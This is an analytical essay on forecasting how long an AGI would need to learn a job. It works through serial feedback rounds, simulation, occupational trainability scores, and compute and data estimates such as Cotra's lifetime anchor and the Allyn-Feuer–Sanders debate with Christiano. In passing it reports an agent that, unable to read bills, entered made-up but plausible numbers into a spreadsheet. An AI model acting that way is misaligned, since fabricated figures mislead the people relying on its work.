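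| Preparing and correcting returns | 1,000 | The trainee | No |
| Going over work with a senior colleague | 250 | The conversation | Yes |
| Calls and meetings with clients | 150 | The conversation | Yes |
| Waiting for documents with nothing else to do | 200 | The client | Yes |

The last three rows add up to 600 of 2,000 hours, so w is 0.3. The trainee is idle for only a third of this waiting time. Conversations count as waiting because an AGI cannot make a client talk faster, however quickly it thinks.

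Some of these entries could be reclassified. If another AI system could review the returns well enough to replace the senior colleague, 250 hours would move to the active part, w would fall to 0.175, and T in the example would fall from 0.68 to 0.56 years. But human review can take a lot of time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare finished pieces of work from 44 occupations. Tasks in the full set take a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison in the subset that the experts graded took more than an hour. Suppose a trainee spends seven hours on a task and then an hour hearing what was wrong with it. An AI that did the task instantly would still need the hour of feedback, so it could complete this cycle at most eight times faster.

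Researchers could replace the invented hours with real ones by asking trainees to keep diaries or fill in surveys. METR (2026), for instance, asked respondents to a survey of AI use how they divide their working time among activities. The software that Wang and colleagues built to study their freelancers could provide a more precise record. It logs mouse and keyboard actions along with screenshots, divides the record wherever the screen changes sharply, and uses a language model to merge the pieces into meaningful steps, such as formatting a spreadsheet. But it doesn't record anything that happens away from the computer, so researchers couldn't tell whether a forty-minute gap was a client meeting or lunch.

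Even a perfect diary would miss some waits, because people fill them with other work. In January our accountant estimates the tax a client will owe on the quarter's profits, and in April she learns how far off she was. The three-month wait doesn't appear in her diary, because she spent it working for other clients. An AGI working ten times faster would finish that same work in about nine days and then have nothing to do until April. A busy trainee's diary could give a w close to zero even if the trainee was learning from events that take years.

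To find these hidden waits, the forecaster has to list the events that must follow one another and add up the shortest time they could take. If the accountant needs to make four quarterly estimates, each correcting the last, the sequence takes about a year. A thousand copies of an AGI could follow a thousand clients through that year, but they could not see the fourth quarter's results before the third's. The floor for this job would then be one year instead of 0.4, and no value of s or p would lower it. (Old files might let the AI skip much of the sequence, provided the firm had kept its estimates as well as the final results.)

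### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a job as a fixed body of knowledge. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that tasks differ between workers and, for the same worker, from one day to the next. One of his examples is recognising a type of cell on slides prepared in a particular laboratory's way, a task too specific to justify its own training programme.

Changes to a job hold back slow learners most. Suppose an AI would need 6.8 years to learn a fixed version of a job, so it learns about 15% of the job a year. If a fifth of what it knows goes out of date each year, its knowledge levels off at around 74% of the job and it never becomes fully competent. If it needed only 0.68 years to learn the fixed version, the same rate of change would delay it by less than three weeks. H already includes some relearning because it comes from people in real jobs, so the formula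 probably overstates T slightly for fast learners and understates it for slow ones.

The formula also gives a finite answer for every job, even one that requires a skill the system cannot learn. Wang and colleagues describe two failures that looked similar. In one, an agent could not extract data from images of bills, so it entered made-up but plausible numbers in a spreadsheet. When the researchers gave it a record of how a person had done the task, it followed that procedure and got the right answer. In the other, an agent could not navigate the files, and a record of the human procedure did not help, probably because the agent already knew the steps but could not carry them out. For a skill like that, e is effectively infinite, and averaging it with the skills the system can learn hides the problem. Even an AGI as defined here, which can learn nearly any job, might have a few such gaps.

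The formula also assumes that the AGI can get into the workplace and see what a trainee would see. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require personal data, proprietary software or communication between people, and an accountant's work involves all three. A firm that lets an AGI in may still show it only some clients' files, keep it out of meetings, or limit how many copies can talk to its staff. If such limits cancelled the benefit of pooling in the example, p would fall from 3 to 1, and learning the job would take about a year and a half instead of eight months. Employers can also forbid copies from sharing what they learn about one client with copies working for another, and confidentiality rules will often require employers to do so.

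## Counting attempts and the wait for feedback

Forecasters can also estimate learning time without a figure for human training. They count how many times a learner has to try something, wait for the result and adjust before trying again. An episode is one attempt, from the first action to the feedback that shows how it went. Suppose a hundred copies of an AGI each prepare a tax return on Monday and get it back with corrections on Tuesday. That makes a hundred episodes but only one round, because no copy could use another's corrections while it was working. The calendar depends on the rounds:

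serial learning time = number of successive rounds × wait for each round's feedback

The wait here includes the time spent on the attempt itself. If an AGI needed 200 rounds of two days each to become a competent tax preparer, it would take 400 days, whether a hundred copies took part or ten thousand. Extra copies shorten this only if the learner gains enough from each larger round to need fewer rounds. The method covers much the same delays as the waiting part of the conversion formula, but calculates them from the feedback a job provides.

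### The case for thirty years

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) relied on this kind of reasoning for its forecast and started a long argument. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who was a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote it to answer a question set by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for an essay contest. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This describes a trained worker, so any time the system spends learning has to fit in before 2043.

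They put the chance of such AI by 2043 at 0.4%, the product of ten probabilities. One of the ten is a 40% chance that somebody finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans do. Removing that factor alone raises the total from 0.4% to 1%, so their doubts about learning speed explain only a small part of their pessimism. (Whether anyone should multiply ten numbers like these is a separate dispute.)

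The essay argues that people acquire almost every important skill by acting, seeing what happens and acting again, which AI researchers call reinforcement learning. It describes a child raised strapped to a chair, with no human contact and only films, sounds, tastes and massage to learn from. Some combination of these might produce an adult who could stand up, walk out and go to college, but it would be hard to find. The essay estimates that people need 20 to 30 years of trial and correction to learn complex skilled work. A faster computer may learn more from each result, but it can't make the results arrive sooner.

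They illustrate this with an AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving its technique after each, and say it can't finish any faster than a human chef could. That's true of the baking time for each soufflé, but the AI can bake around the clock. Baking is slow compared with computation, but a hundred soufflés still take little time compared with a career. If each takes an hour, a chef that never sleeps finishes them all in just over four days, while a person who bakes four a day needs twenty-five.

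The date of 2073 also depends on an assumption about hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected computers able to run a human-scale AGI only shortly before 2043, if by then. A system that learned as people do would start its thirty years of learning at that point and be ready to work as a chemist or lawyer around 2073.

Thirty years counts everything since infancy, which is too long for a system that can already read and write. The essay describes how developers could avoid repeating the early years by training one system to the level of a high-school graduate, saving it, and having copies study every subject at the same time. By the essay's figures, a system with the knowledge of an eighteen-year-old would need about twelve more years. That is still a long time, but the copies would learn all the professions during those same years.

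### Three ways to avoid the wait

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not claim that the wait is unavoidable. They describe three ways in which developers might escape it:

- Developers could build realistic simulations of the tasks and let the AGI practise inside them. The difficulty is the great variety of tasks, many of them hard to simulate.
- They could record people at work on a huge scale, with cameras or even sensors on their bodies, and train on the recordings. This might produce a "collegiate" AGI that could pick up advanced tasks quickly, if people agreed to the recording.
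- Many copies could practise in the real world at once and update a shared model. Some of the experience would go to waste, because the copies would bake a hundred soufflés from the same bad recipe before any of them could correct it.

They thought 40% might be too high for all of these together, partly because programs that learned games by playing had beaten programs that learned from even the largest and best collections of human games. This is evidence against relying on recordings, but the programs that learned by playing practised in a perfect simulation, so it is also good evidence for using simulations where they are available. They also asked whether anyone would look for a shortcut while ordinary, human-style training was certain to work within a generation, but companies competing to sell the first artificial lawyer presumably would.

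Some developers have since begun to try the first two. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites reports that start-ups build virtual workplaces where AI systems can practise, with an email inbox, a chat account, coding tools and a web browser. It also cites a report that Meta has started to capture its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents that do office work. None of these reports shows that an AI has learned a whole job this way, but they do make the essay's doubt about motive look misplaced.

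### Christiano's sums

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of models on human preferences, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that he could not see why the length of the sequence should be an obstacle at all. He argued that a person can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, and the forecast covered twenty. Someone who already has the basics, he added, can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine within tens of hours. He supported his argument with three calculations that are easy to check.

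One estimate concerns research and development, which a person can do after about 20 years of experience. If an AI and its surroundings both run ten times faster, it needs 2 years without any help from parallel copies. But Christiano claimed a tenfold speed-up of the surroundings only for most of the environments that matter in hardware and software research, where much of the waiting is for computers. If 30% of the 20 years went on events that kept their ordinary pace, as in the accountant's example, the total would be 7.4 years.

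Christiano also extrapolated from existing reinforcement learning that a system might need about 10,000 episodes in sequence, with a massive number of others running in parallel. At one hour each, the sequence would take 10,000 hours, or about 1.1 years without a break. If the feedback came from people who work forty hours a week, it would take 4.8 years. Christiano thought an hour was a cautious figure because he found it hard to think of a physical task that doesn't give rich feedback sooner.

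The third is about copies. Developers could easily run tens of thousands, and Christiano thought it extremely likely that 10,000 could cut the serial time at least tenfold, which was all the argument needed. On average, this is a modest requirement. Ten thousand copies working for 2 years accumulate 20,000 years of experience, a thousand times what the person had, so they could waste 99.9% of it and still finish on time. Each tenfold increase in the number of copies would have to shorten the sequence by only about 44%. But no number of copies will shorten a chain like the accountant's quarterly estimates.

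Christiano thought AI was much worse than people at learning quickly, and would probably transform the economy long before it caught up. His calculations were meant to show what would follow if AI could learn as efficiently as people, as the essay assumed.

### What Sanders conceded

Sanders gave up a good deal. He agreed that serial learning would be no obstacle if AGI existed already, and said that it became one only as AGI arrived closer to the deadline. An AGI developed in 2038 would have about four years to learn nearly every human task. He accepted almost all of what Christiano had written about parallel learning, saw no insurmountable barriers, and was open to a figure above 40%. (His co-author, he added, was somewhat more pessimistic.)

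He still maintained that an AGI that can't easily simulate its surroundings has to learn from real events, and that it has to learn in sequence when it needs to see the consequences of its own earlier actions. He said he struggled to imagine a program becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on vast numbers of children in parallel. But in the same passage he suggested that an AGI might get around even this by first becoming excellent at AI research, using that to become excellent at many other things, and then transferring what it had learned to teaching swimming, without any child drowning in the process.

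Christiano estimated that with human-level learning, "things would probably work in <2 years" unless parallel learning was surprisingly inefficient. Sanders answered that companies very rarely appoint a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever or well read in business the candidate is. This may be partly irrational, but a chief executive does need many skills that take years to refine, such as building relationships with customers, suppliers, shareholders and staff. To do the job within two years, an AGI would have to learn better than a person does. It might simulate how a potential business partner would react to different approaches, or work as a manager in 1,000 companies and combine what all the copies had learned.

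The example is a stronger argument against fast learning when there is one learner than when there are a thousand. A thousand managers would see more hirings, strikes and lost customers in a year than any chief executive sees in a lifetime. But they could not see within a year how a five-year investment turned out. Sanders made much the same distinction, saying that an AGI could learn very fast whatever it could get from reading, thinking or simulation, but would learn more slowly whatever depended on feedback that was expensive, rare or long delayed.

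His concession about dates also shows that the 40% depends on when AGI arrives, as well as on how fast it learns. Christiano guessed that the authors had in mind a 10% chance of a delay of less than a year, 40% for one to ten years, 30% for ten to twenty, and 20% for more than twenty. With those figures, an AGI that arrived at the start of 2023 would have an 80% chance of learning its jobs before 2043. One that arrived in 2033 would have a 50% chance, and one that arrived in 2042 only 10%, although the belief about learning speed is the same in all three cases. A forecaster who wants a learning time should therefore ask for the distribution of delays, without a deadline.

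### When feedback takes a day or a quarter

Christiano's estimate of 1.1 years depends on waiting one hour for feedback in each round. The table shows how the total changes with different waits, first for his 10,000 rounds and then for learners that need far fewer.

| Wait per round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 7 days |
| One hour | 10 hours | 4 days | 1.1 years |
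| One day | 10 days | 100 days | 27 years |
| One week | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 192 years |
| One quarter | 2.5 years | 25 years | 2,500 years |

Ten thousand rounds of feedback take 27 years at one round a day, which is close to the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from, and about 2,500 years at one round a quarter. Yet people do learn jobs in which important results arrive quarterly. A chief executive with 25 years in business has seen 100 quarters, and many good chief executives have seen fewer.

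People need so few rounds partly because they start with relevant experience. Christiano's example is learning to drive, which draws on years of walking. People also learn far more from each round than a program that receives only a pass or fail result, which is at most one bit of information per attempt. Ten thousand such attempts, one per round, would give the program at most 10,000 bits, about enough to store 200 words of plain text. A senior accountant can write that many words of comments on a single tax return, explaining what went wrong. A trainee also learns from other people's mistakes and from early signs, such as a client who stops returning calls before the quarter's results are in.

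Radiology illustrates how wide the gap can be. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, because it would get far more experience. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that by 2023 radiologists were using AI tools regularly and were in short supply. They quote Kevin Fischer, who built an AI company with radiologists and attributed this partly to a radiologist's ability to recognise a rare condition after seeing one example. He thought nobody knew how to make a model do the same.

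The wait for feedback depends on the job, and anyone can find out roughly how long it is, but the number of rounds needed depends on the learner. The figure of ten thousand was an extrapolation from the reinforcement learning of 2023, and a system that needed that many rounds for everything would be a poor candidate for an AGI that can learn nearly any job. If the forecaster instead uses the number of rounds that people need, the method returns the human training time, because a hundred quarters is twenty-five years. The forecaster then still needs the experience multiplier, e, which nobody has measured for a whole job.

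Counting rounds is still useful because it shows which waits would matter if the learner were inefficient, and it discourages applying one delay to a whole job. Suppose a trainee tax accountant needs 200 rounds of next-day correction on returns and 4 rounds of quarterly estimates. The returns take 200 days and the estimates take a year. The trainee can learn both at the same time, so the job takes a year to learn. Halving the rounds for returns would save no time, while removing one quarterly round would save three months.

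### AlphaZero and the self-driving car

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned board games by playing against itself. According to the essay, it played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. Playing that many hour-long games one after another would take about 5,000 years, so no human could learn this way. AlphaZero could because the whole game exists inside the computer and a few lines of code can tell who won, which lets it make moves and get feedback very quickly.

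A self-driving car has neither advantage. Test cars have to drive real miles, and nobody wants to repeat a crash, the most informative event. Companies therefore pay test drivers and labellers to judge the car's behaviour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that gathering this data had cost billions of dollars, and that Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, had been working for 14 years by 2023 without reaching human-level performance. Sanders also wrote in the discussion that self-driving cars were taking much longer to learn than teenagers do.

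The comparison with teenagers is not quite fair, since a seventeen-year-old has already spent seventeen years learning to see and to predict what people will do. A single training run for a driving system might well be shorter than a course of driving lessons. Sanders answered that the slow part is not the training run but the repeated cycle of putting the system on the road, collecting data, training on it, and going out again with a better plan for what to collect. Faster chips shorten only the training step.

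Christiano doubted that the cars showed anything about serial learning. The essay had already attributed their slow progress to missing algorithms and too little computing power. Either would explain the delay on its own, so he could not see how the delay was also evidence for a third obstacle. This seems right. Nobody in 2023 had a human-level learner to put in a car, so the cars could not show how long such a learner would take. They do show how long a round takes without an adequate simulation.

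Forecasts of self-driving cars also show how badly experts can judge a task of this sort. The essay lists 31 forecasts of when the cars would arrive, made between 1940 and 2023. It grades 27 as overoptimistic and the other four as still open at the time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, expected them by 1985. The list's entries for 2016 include Baidu's chief scientist and Volkswagen, who expected them in 2019, and the heads of Ford, BMW and Lyft, who expected them in 2021. Eight entries come from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who usually predicted them a year or two ahead. The list is imperfect evidence because two people arguing that AI progress is slow compiled it, it contains no forecast that proved too pessimistic, and some of the entries would come true if pilot taxi services counted. Christiano made a similar mistake. In 2017 his middle estimate was that the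 public would be able to hail a driverless taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, and the true number was none or one, depending on how one counted Phoenix. He still gave roughly an 80% chance to human-level driving within ten years.

Driverless services have expanded well beyond what the essay describes. By 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and the number of cities may well be higher by late 2026. Its rival Cruise lost its funding from General Motors at the end of 2024. The forecasters were wrong about the date, but so was anyone who took their failure as a sign that the task was close to impossible. In 2023 Sanders said he roughly expected driverless taxis all over the United States by 2030, with few elsewhere, and that cars able to quickly learn a new country's signs and rules would be a strong reason to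 expect AGI sooner. The speed of that learning is worth watching because it shows how long a trained system needs to learn the next city, separately from the sixteen years Waymo took to reach its fifth.

### How much simulation can replace

Simulation shortens the wait by replacing a real result with a computed one. Every large self-driving project uses it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a simulation is only as good as its model of the world, and a good model of the world is much of what the system is trying to learn. For example, a car trained in a simulation where pedestrians always look before crossing will learn the wrong way to drive around real ones.

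Their robotics example shows what a good simulation could achieve in 2023. DeepMind had taught small two-legged robots to play football, with a great deal of practice in a detailed simulation. The robots performed better than any others of the same model, but they walked slowly for their size and routinely tripped on flat ground.

Office tasks vary at least as much in how accurately they can be simulated. A simulated tax return can be nearly perfect because the tax code determines the right answer, but simulating a client requires a model of how clients behave, including those who pay household bills from the company account. Developers might build that model from records or have another AI play the client, but an AGI trained with simulated clients could become very good at handling them without learning to handle real ones.

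Even a very good simulation may leave a long wait if the learner needs many rounds of feedback. Suppose a job would take 10,000 quarterly rounds, and simulation instantly replaces 99% of them. The remaining 100 still take 25 years. Replacing 99.9% cuts the wait to 2.5 years, and finishing within a year would require replacing all but four rounds. For a learner that needed only 100 quarterly rounds, replacing 96% would be enough. More efficient learners can therefore rely on much less complete simulations, which is a reason to be careful about treating better learning and better simulation as two independent pieces of good luck.

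### Which jobs give fast, checkable feedback

Tomei and Klein Teeselink have tried to find out which jobs are more like AlphaZero's. They took 17,951 tasks from O*NET, covering 894 occupations, and had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score how feasible it would be to build a software environment in which an AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning. They wrote the scoring instructions with reinforcement learning experts.

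The model first decided whether a task needs a body. If it does, the task scores zero, and 43.9% of the tasks did. It then rated each of the others from 1 to 10 on eight properties:

- how objectively someone can check the result
- how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information the learner can see
- how much one instance of the task differs from the next
- how long a chain of decisions it involves
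- how soon and in how much detail feedback arrives
- whether software can operate the necessary tools directly
- whether the work leaves a finished product that someone can inspect

The researchers averaged the eight ratings and rescaled the result so that eight ones give 0 and eight tens give 100. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance. The model took the occupation into account, so drafting a letter gets different ratings for a legal secretary, who mostly works from templates, and a chief executive, whose letter may decide a merger.

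| Occupation or group | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 76.1 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 75.2 |
| Travel agents | 71.6 |
| Tax preparers | 70.9 |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 56.1 |
| Office and administrative support | 53.2 |
| Business and financial occupations | 50.4 |
| Construction | 7.6 |
| Dishwashers, stonemasons and 45 others | 0 |

Tax preparers rank seventh of all 894, which confirms that judging AGI by tax work makes it look like a quick learner. The score rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. By seniority, it is highest for mid-level workers, at 42.9, and lowest for executives, at 34.2. On this evidence, the job Sanders chose, chief executive, is one of the less trainable jobs in an office.

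The scores differ in places from those of a well-known earlier index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which measures whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The correlation between the two is 0.91 across all tasks, but much of this comes from both giving physical work low scores. Among tasks that need no body, it falls to 0.38. Power plant operators, air traffic controllers and railway conductors rank higher for reinforcement learning than for help from a language model, because they write little but can see from their instruments almost at once whether an action worked. Musicians and chief executives rank higher for help from a language model. It can save them time on their text, but people disagree about whether the result is any good, and no simulation captures its consequences.

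The ranking does not seem to depend on which model did the scoring. Occupation scores from two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, correlated with the original scores at about 0.97. This shows that the models interpreted the instructions in the same way, but they might all be wrong in the same way. Tomei and Klein Teeselink suggest comparing the scores with actual automation as a next step. The index also covers only learning in software, so stonemasons score zero even though a robot might one day learn their trade slowly in a yard.

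The averaging is a bigger problem for estimating time. The wait for feedback multiplies the serial learning time, but it is only part of one of the eight ratings being averaged. A task rated 10 on seven properties and 1 on feedback would score 87.5, above every occupation in the study, even if the learner had to wait ten years for each result. Such a task is probably rare, since the ratings mostly rise and fall together. But a forecaster estimating how long a job would take should look up the feedback and simulation ratings of its slowest essential task, and find out how many days that feedback takes to arrive.

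## Counting the data and computation a job requires

A forecaster can also leave human calendars aside and ask how much computing the learning takes:

computing time = operations needed ÷ operations per second

An operation here is a floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. The same division works with bits of information in place of operations. Either way, the answer covers only the time the machine spends computing, so any wait for a client's receipts must be added. The number of operations is the hard part to estimate, and published figures and guesses for it differ by more than a factor of a trillion.

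### The lifetime anchor

Much of the later argument starts from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is different from learning a job such as accountancy, but she needed a figure for training a general learner, and she took the human brain as proof that such training is possible.

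Cotra's "lifetime anchor" supposes that training takes about as much computation as a brain performs between birth and adulthood. Steven Byrnes (2021) explains the calculation in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the middle estimate in a separate report by Joseph Carlsmith. Over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. Cotra then multiplied by about 1,000, because she expected the first human-made learners to be much less efficient than a brain, and ruled out some very low values. According to the research institute Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her report, her final median was about 10²⁸ operations, and she gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

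She distrusted it partly because it was so cheap. In 2019, 10²⁴ operations cost about $10 million, and DeepMind had already used 10²³ on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. If that little computation could produce a transformative model, some rich company should have produced one. Byrnes replies that nobody could have, at any price, because nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm. His reply works only for someone who already thinks that a new algorithm is missing.

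### How much experience one sample must span

Most of the weight went to estimates based on how artificial neural networks learn. In simplified form, and with L for the quantity Cotra called H (which here means the human baseline), they use this formula:

training operations = F × L × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person would in one second. For a model that reads, a subjective second covers about three or four words. D is the number of training samples, which rises with the size of the model. L is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

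Our accountant's work has several horizons. A mistyped figure may show up within seconds, a flawed return the next day when the reviewer sends it back (about 10⁵ seconds), and a bad quarterly estimate after three months (about 8 million seconds). L measures computation, not calendar time. If the firm has kept last year's estimates and results, a computer can run through a three-month sample in far less than three months.

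Epoch AI lists three ranges for L, with Cotra's weights:

| Horizon | Range of L | Centre of the estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |

The computation required is proportional to L, which Cotra called her largest source of uncertainty. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* discusses an estimate of 10³⁵ operations, the product of 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, 10⁵ seconds per sample and 10¹⁴ samples. It accepts as more likely than not that the number of samples should grow in proportion to model size, and instead criticizes the figure of 10⁵ seconds per sample.

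The same three numbers imply 10¹⁹ seconds of experience, or ten billion human upbringings. A system that needed so much would be a very poor learner by human standards. It might still become an AGI in the sense used here if that training taught it how to learn. In that case, the amount of data it was trained on would not indicate how much it would need to learn its next job.

### What has changed since 2020

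Cotra warned when she released the draft that her numbers were "very much in flux", and by 2022 she had moved her forecast from about 2050 to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that 2050 came to seem so late mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, based largely on one study of image classifiers. Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 suggest 200%, a tripling every year. Combined with growth in spending and hardware, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in her model.

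The correction affects learning time as well as the arrival date, because the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ operations is a requirement for 2020 methods. Cotra assumed this requirement would halve every three and a half years. A machine that sustains 10²⁰ operations per second would take 3.2 years to meet the 2020 requirement. Six years of progress at Cotra's rate would cut that to about one year, while six years of efficiency tripling annually would cut it to 38 hours. No one knows whether progress on language models transfers to a different kind of learner, so the 38 hours only illustrates how quickly such figures become outdated.

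Alexander also thinks that METR's results rule out the shortest horizons, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that horizons of years are unlikely to be necessary because people can split up most long projects. This conflates the length of task that a finished model can complete, which METR measures, with L, the amount of experience that one training sample has to cover. A model that trained mostly on short samples and could then do a day's work would be evidence for a small L. Alexander makes a stronger point when he reports that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's forecast.

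### Three hours or three centuries

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept the lifetime anchor and think it more plausible than the horizon estimates because people learn from one lifetime of data. But they put the requirement at about 10³⁰ operations, a million times the raw figure of 10²⁴. The machine that sustains 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by their figures) would take just under three hours to perform 10²⁴ operations and about 317 years to perform 10³⁰.

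Both calculations use about thirty years of experience, so the whole gap comes from how much a brain computes in a second. The figure of 10¹⁵ treats the brain as having 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, each of which fires about once a second and performs one operation when it does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this by about five orders of magnitude, for two reasons:

- Real neurons are complicated. One study of the commonest type in the human cortex needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units, with hundreds of thousands of parameters, to reproduce a single neuron's behaviour. This adds three orders of magnitude.
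- A neuron also computes when it stays silent, because it has to "decide" whether to fire, and it can fire about 100 times a second. This adds two more.

The essay starts from a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ and arrives at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Its estimate of 317 years uses the top of that range, and the bottom would give 32 years. The essay also corrects a chip company's estimate for training a brain-sized language model and gets a total of 8 × 10³⁴ operations, which would take the same machine 25 million years. It describes this second calculation as more likely to be close to correct.

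The study of the single neuron is evidence that neurons do more than the simplest models allow, but it doesn't show that a learning system has to reproduce everything they do. A neuron also has to keep itself alive and work with slow, noisy parts, so some of the behaviour that took 1,000 units to copy may contribute nothing to learning tax law.

To reach the low figure, a machine would have to get through thirty years of experience in under three hours, which means running 100,000 times faster than life. Byrnes scaled up from AlphaStar, which trained for 14 days, and estimated that 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days, or about 80 times faster than life. He expects more money and better hardware to increase the speed, but chips have to exchange data, so doubling their number doesn't always double the speed. The learner also needs thirty years of material that a computer can play back that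 fast. Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual environments to supply nearly all of it, with a little real-world practice at the end.

### One gaming card

Byrnes gives a much lower estimate in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He guesses that a human-level AGI will need something like one consumer gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch, and that training will take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. Training Google's PaLM, a 2022 model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's count, and a thousandth of that is about 2.5 × 10²¹. A gaming card sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 290 days, and the larger machine, at 10²⁰ operations per second, would finish in 25 seconds.

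He doesn't defend the number in that essay, beyond saying that it rests on his opinions about what the brain computes. He explains his reasoning more clearly in his 2021 post, where he argues that the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second describes a computer imitating neurons, and that nobody who understood the brain's algorithm would run it that way. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to get the same answer by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. Byrnes's biological example is a ring of about 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around itself. A programmer could replace the ring with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

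He also thinks Cotra's factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Translating neurons into computer operations already includes a large inefficiency, since by his figures a simulated brain would draw about 200 kilowatts, while a real one runs on 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human inventions tend to be worse than nature's would be like raising the 200 kilowatts to 200 megawatts.

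This is a good reason to think the right number could be well below that of a neuron-by-neuron simulation, and it counts against Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure even more than against Cotra's. But it doesn't establish how large the saving would be. Nobody knows how many of the brain's circuits could be replaced by a line of code, and a circuit that stores what someone has learned about ten thousand clients probably couldn't be. The argument also depends on someone discovering the algorithm. Byrnes himself says that decades of work and billions of dollars have not yet uncovered it, and he expects language models never to lead to it. The gaming-card estimate therefore has little relevance for a forecaster who thinks AGI will develop from language models.

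He infers that the brain's algorithm must be fairly simple because its blueprint fits in the genome. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the genome's small size, only billions of bits, to argue that evolution can't have handed down much learning. Their inference is weaker than it looks, because a short genome could still have taken a lot of trial and error to produce, just as a short proof can take centuries to find.

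### Bits in and bits kept

Estimates that count information instead of operations vary about as widely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate how much data reaches a brain by counting nerve fibres. The spinal cord has about 300,000, and each optic nerve has about a million. They cautiously assume one million fibres in total, each carrying 100 bits per second, which makes 10⁸ bits per second. Over thirty years of sixteen-hour days, this comes to roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ bits.

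Other researchers have estimated how much information people express in their behaviour or keep in memory. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, makes about ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit once the reader has seen the letters before it. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds about 10⁹ bits. The last column below shows each total divided by an invented rate of 10⁹ bits per second.

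| What the estimate counts | Bits | Time to process |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory input over 30 years | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 years |
| Behaviour over 30 years of waking hours | 6 × 10⁹ | 6 seconds |
| Contents of long-term memory | 10⁹ | 1 second |

None of the three measures job knowledge. The sensory figure includes repeated views of the same office wall. The behavioural figure is a rate of output, so an accountant who types the same letter every week adds to the total without learning anything. Landauer's figure is the closest in kind because it counts what a person has retained, but it includes everything she remembers, even song lyrics. It is also based on what people can recall or recognise, so it may miss much of the skill they can't put into words.

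As a very rough guess, one could give the job a share of memory in proportion to the time spent on it. Four years of full-time training is 8,000 hours, or just under 5% of the waking hours in thirty years. That share of 10⁹ bits is about six megabytes. An AGI could copy the six megabytes at once if a firm had them on a disk, but no firm does. The learner has to spend time finding the knowledge, and the number of bits it retains doesn't show how much it must read or try first. For example, "The builder puts household bills through the company" takes a few dozen bytes to store, but a newcomer might have to read thousands of transactions to work it out.

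### What the evidence says about e

People often say that AI must have a very high experience multiplier, e, because language models train on so much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. Someone who read three or four words a second, eight hours a day for thirty years, would read about 1.1 billion words, so by this count GPT-3 needed about 200 times as much text as a person.

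Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put GPT-3's training data at about 5 × 10¹² bits, a ten-thousandth of their figure for a person's sensory input. GPT-3 therefore used either 200 times as much data as a person or a ten-thousandth as much, depending on whether the person's visual input is counted. Neither ratio is a proper value for e, because e requires both learners to reach the same standard, and GPT-3 could not do an adult's job.

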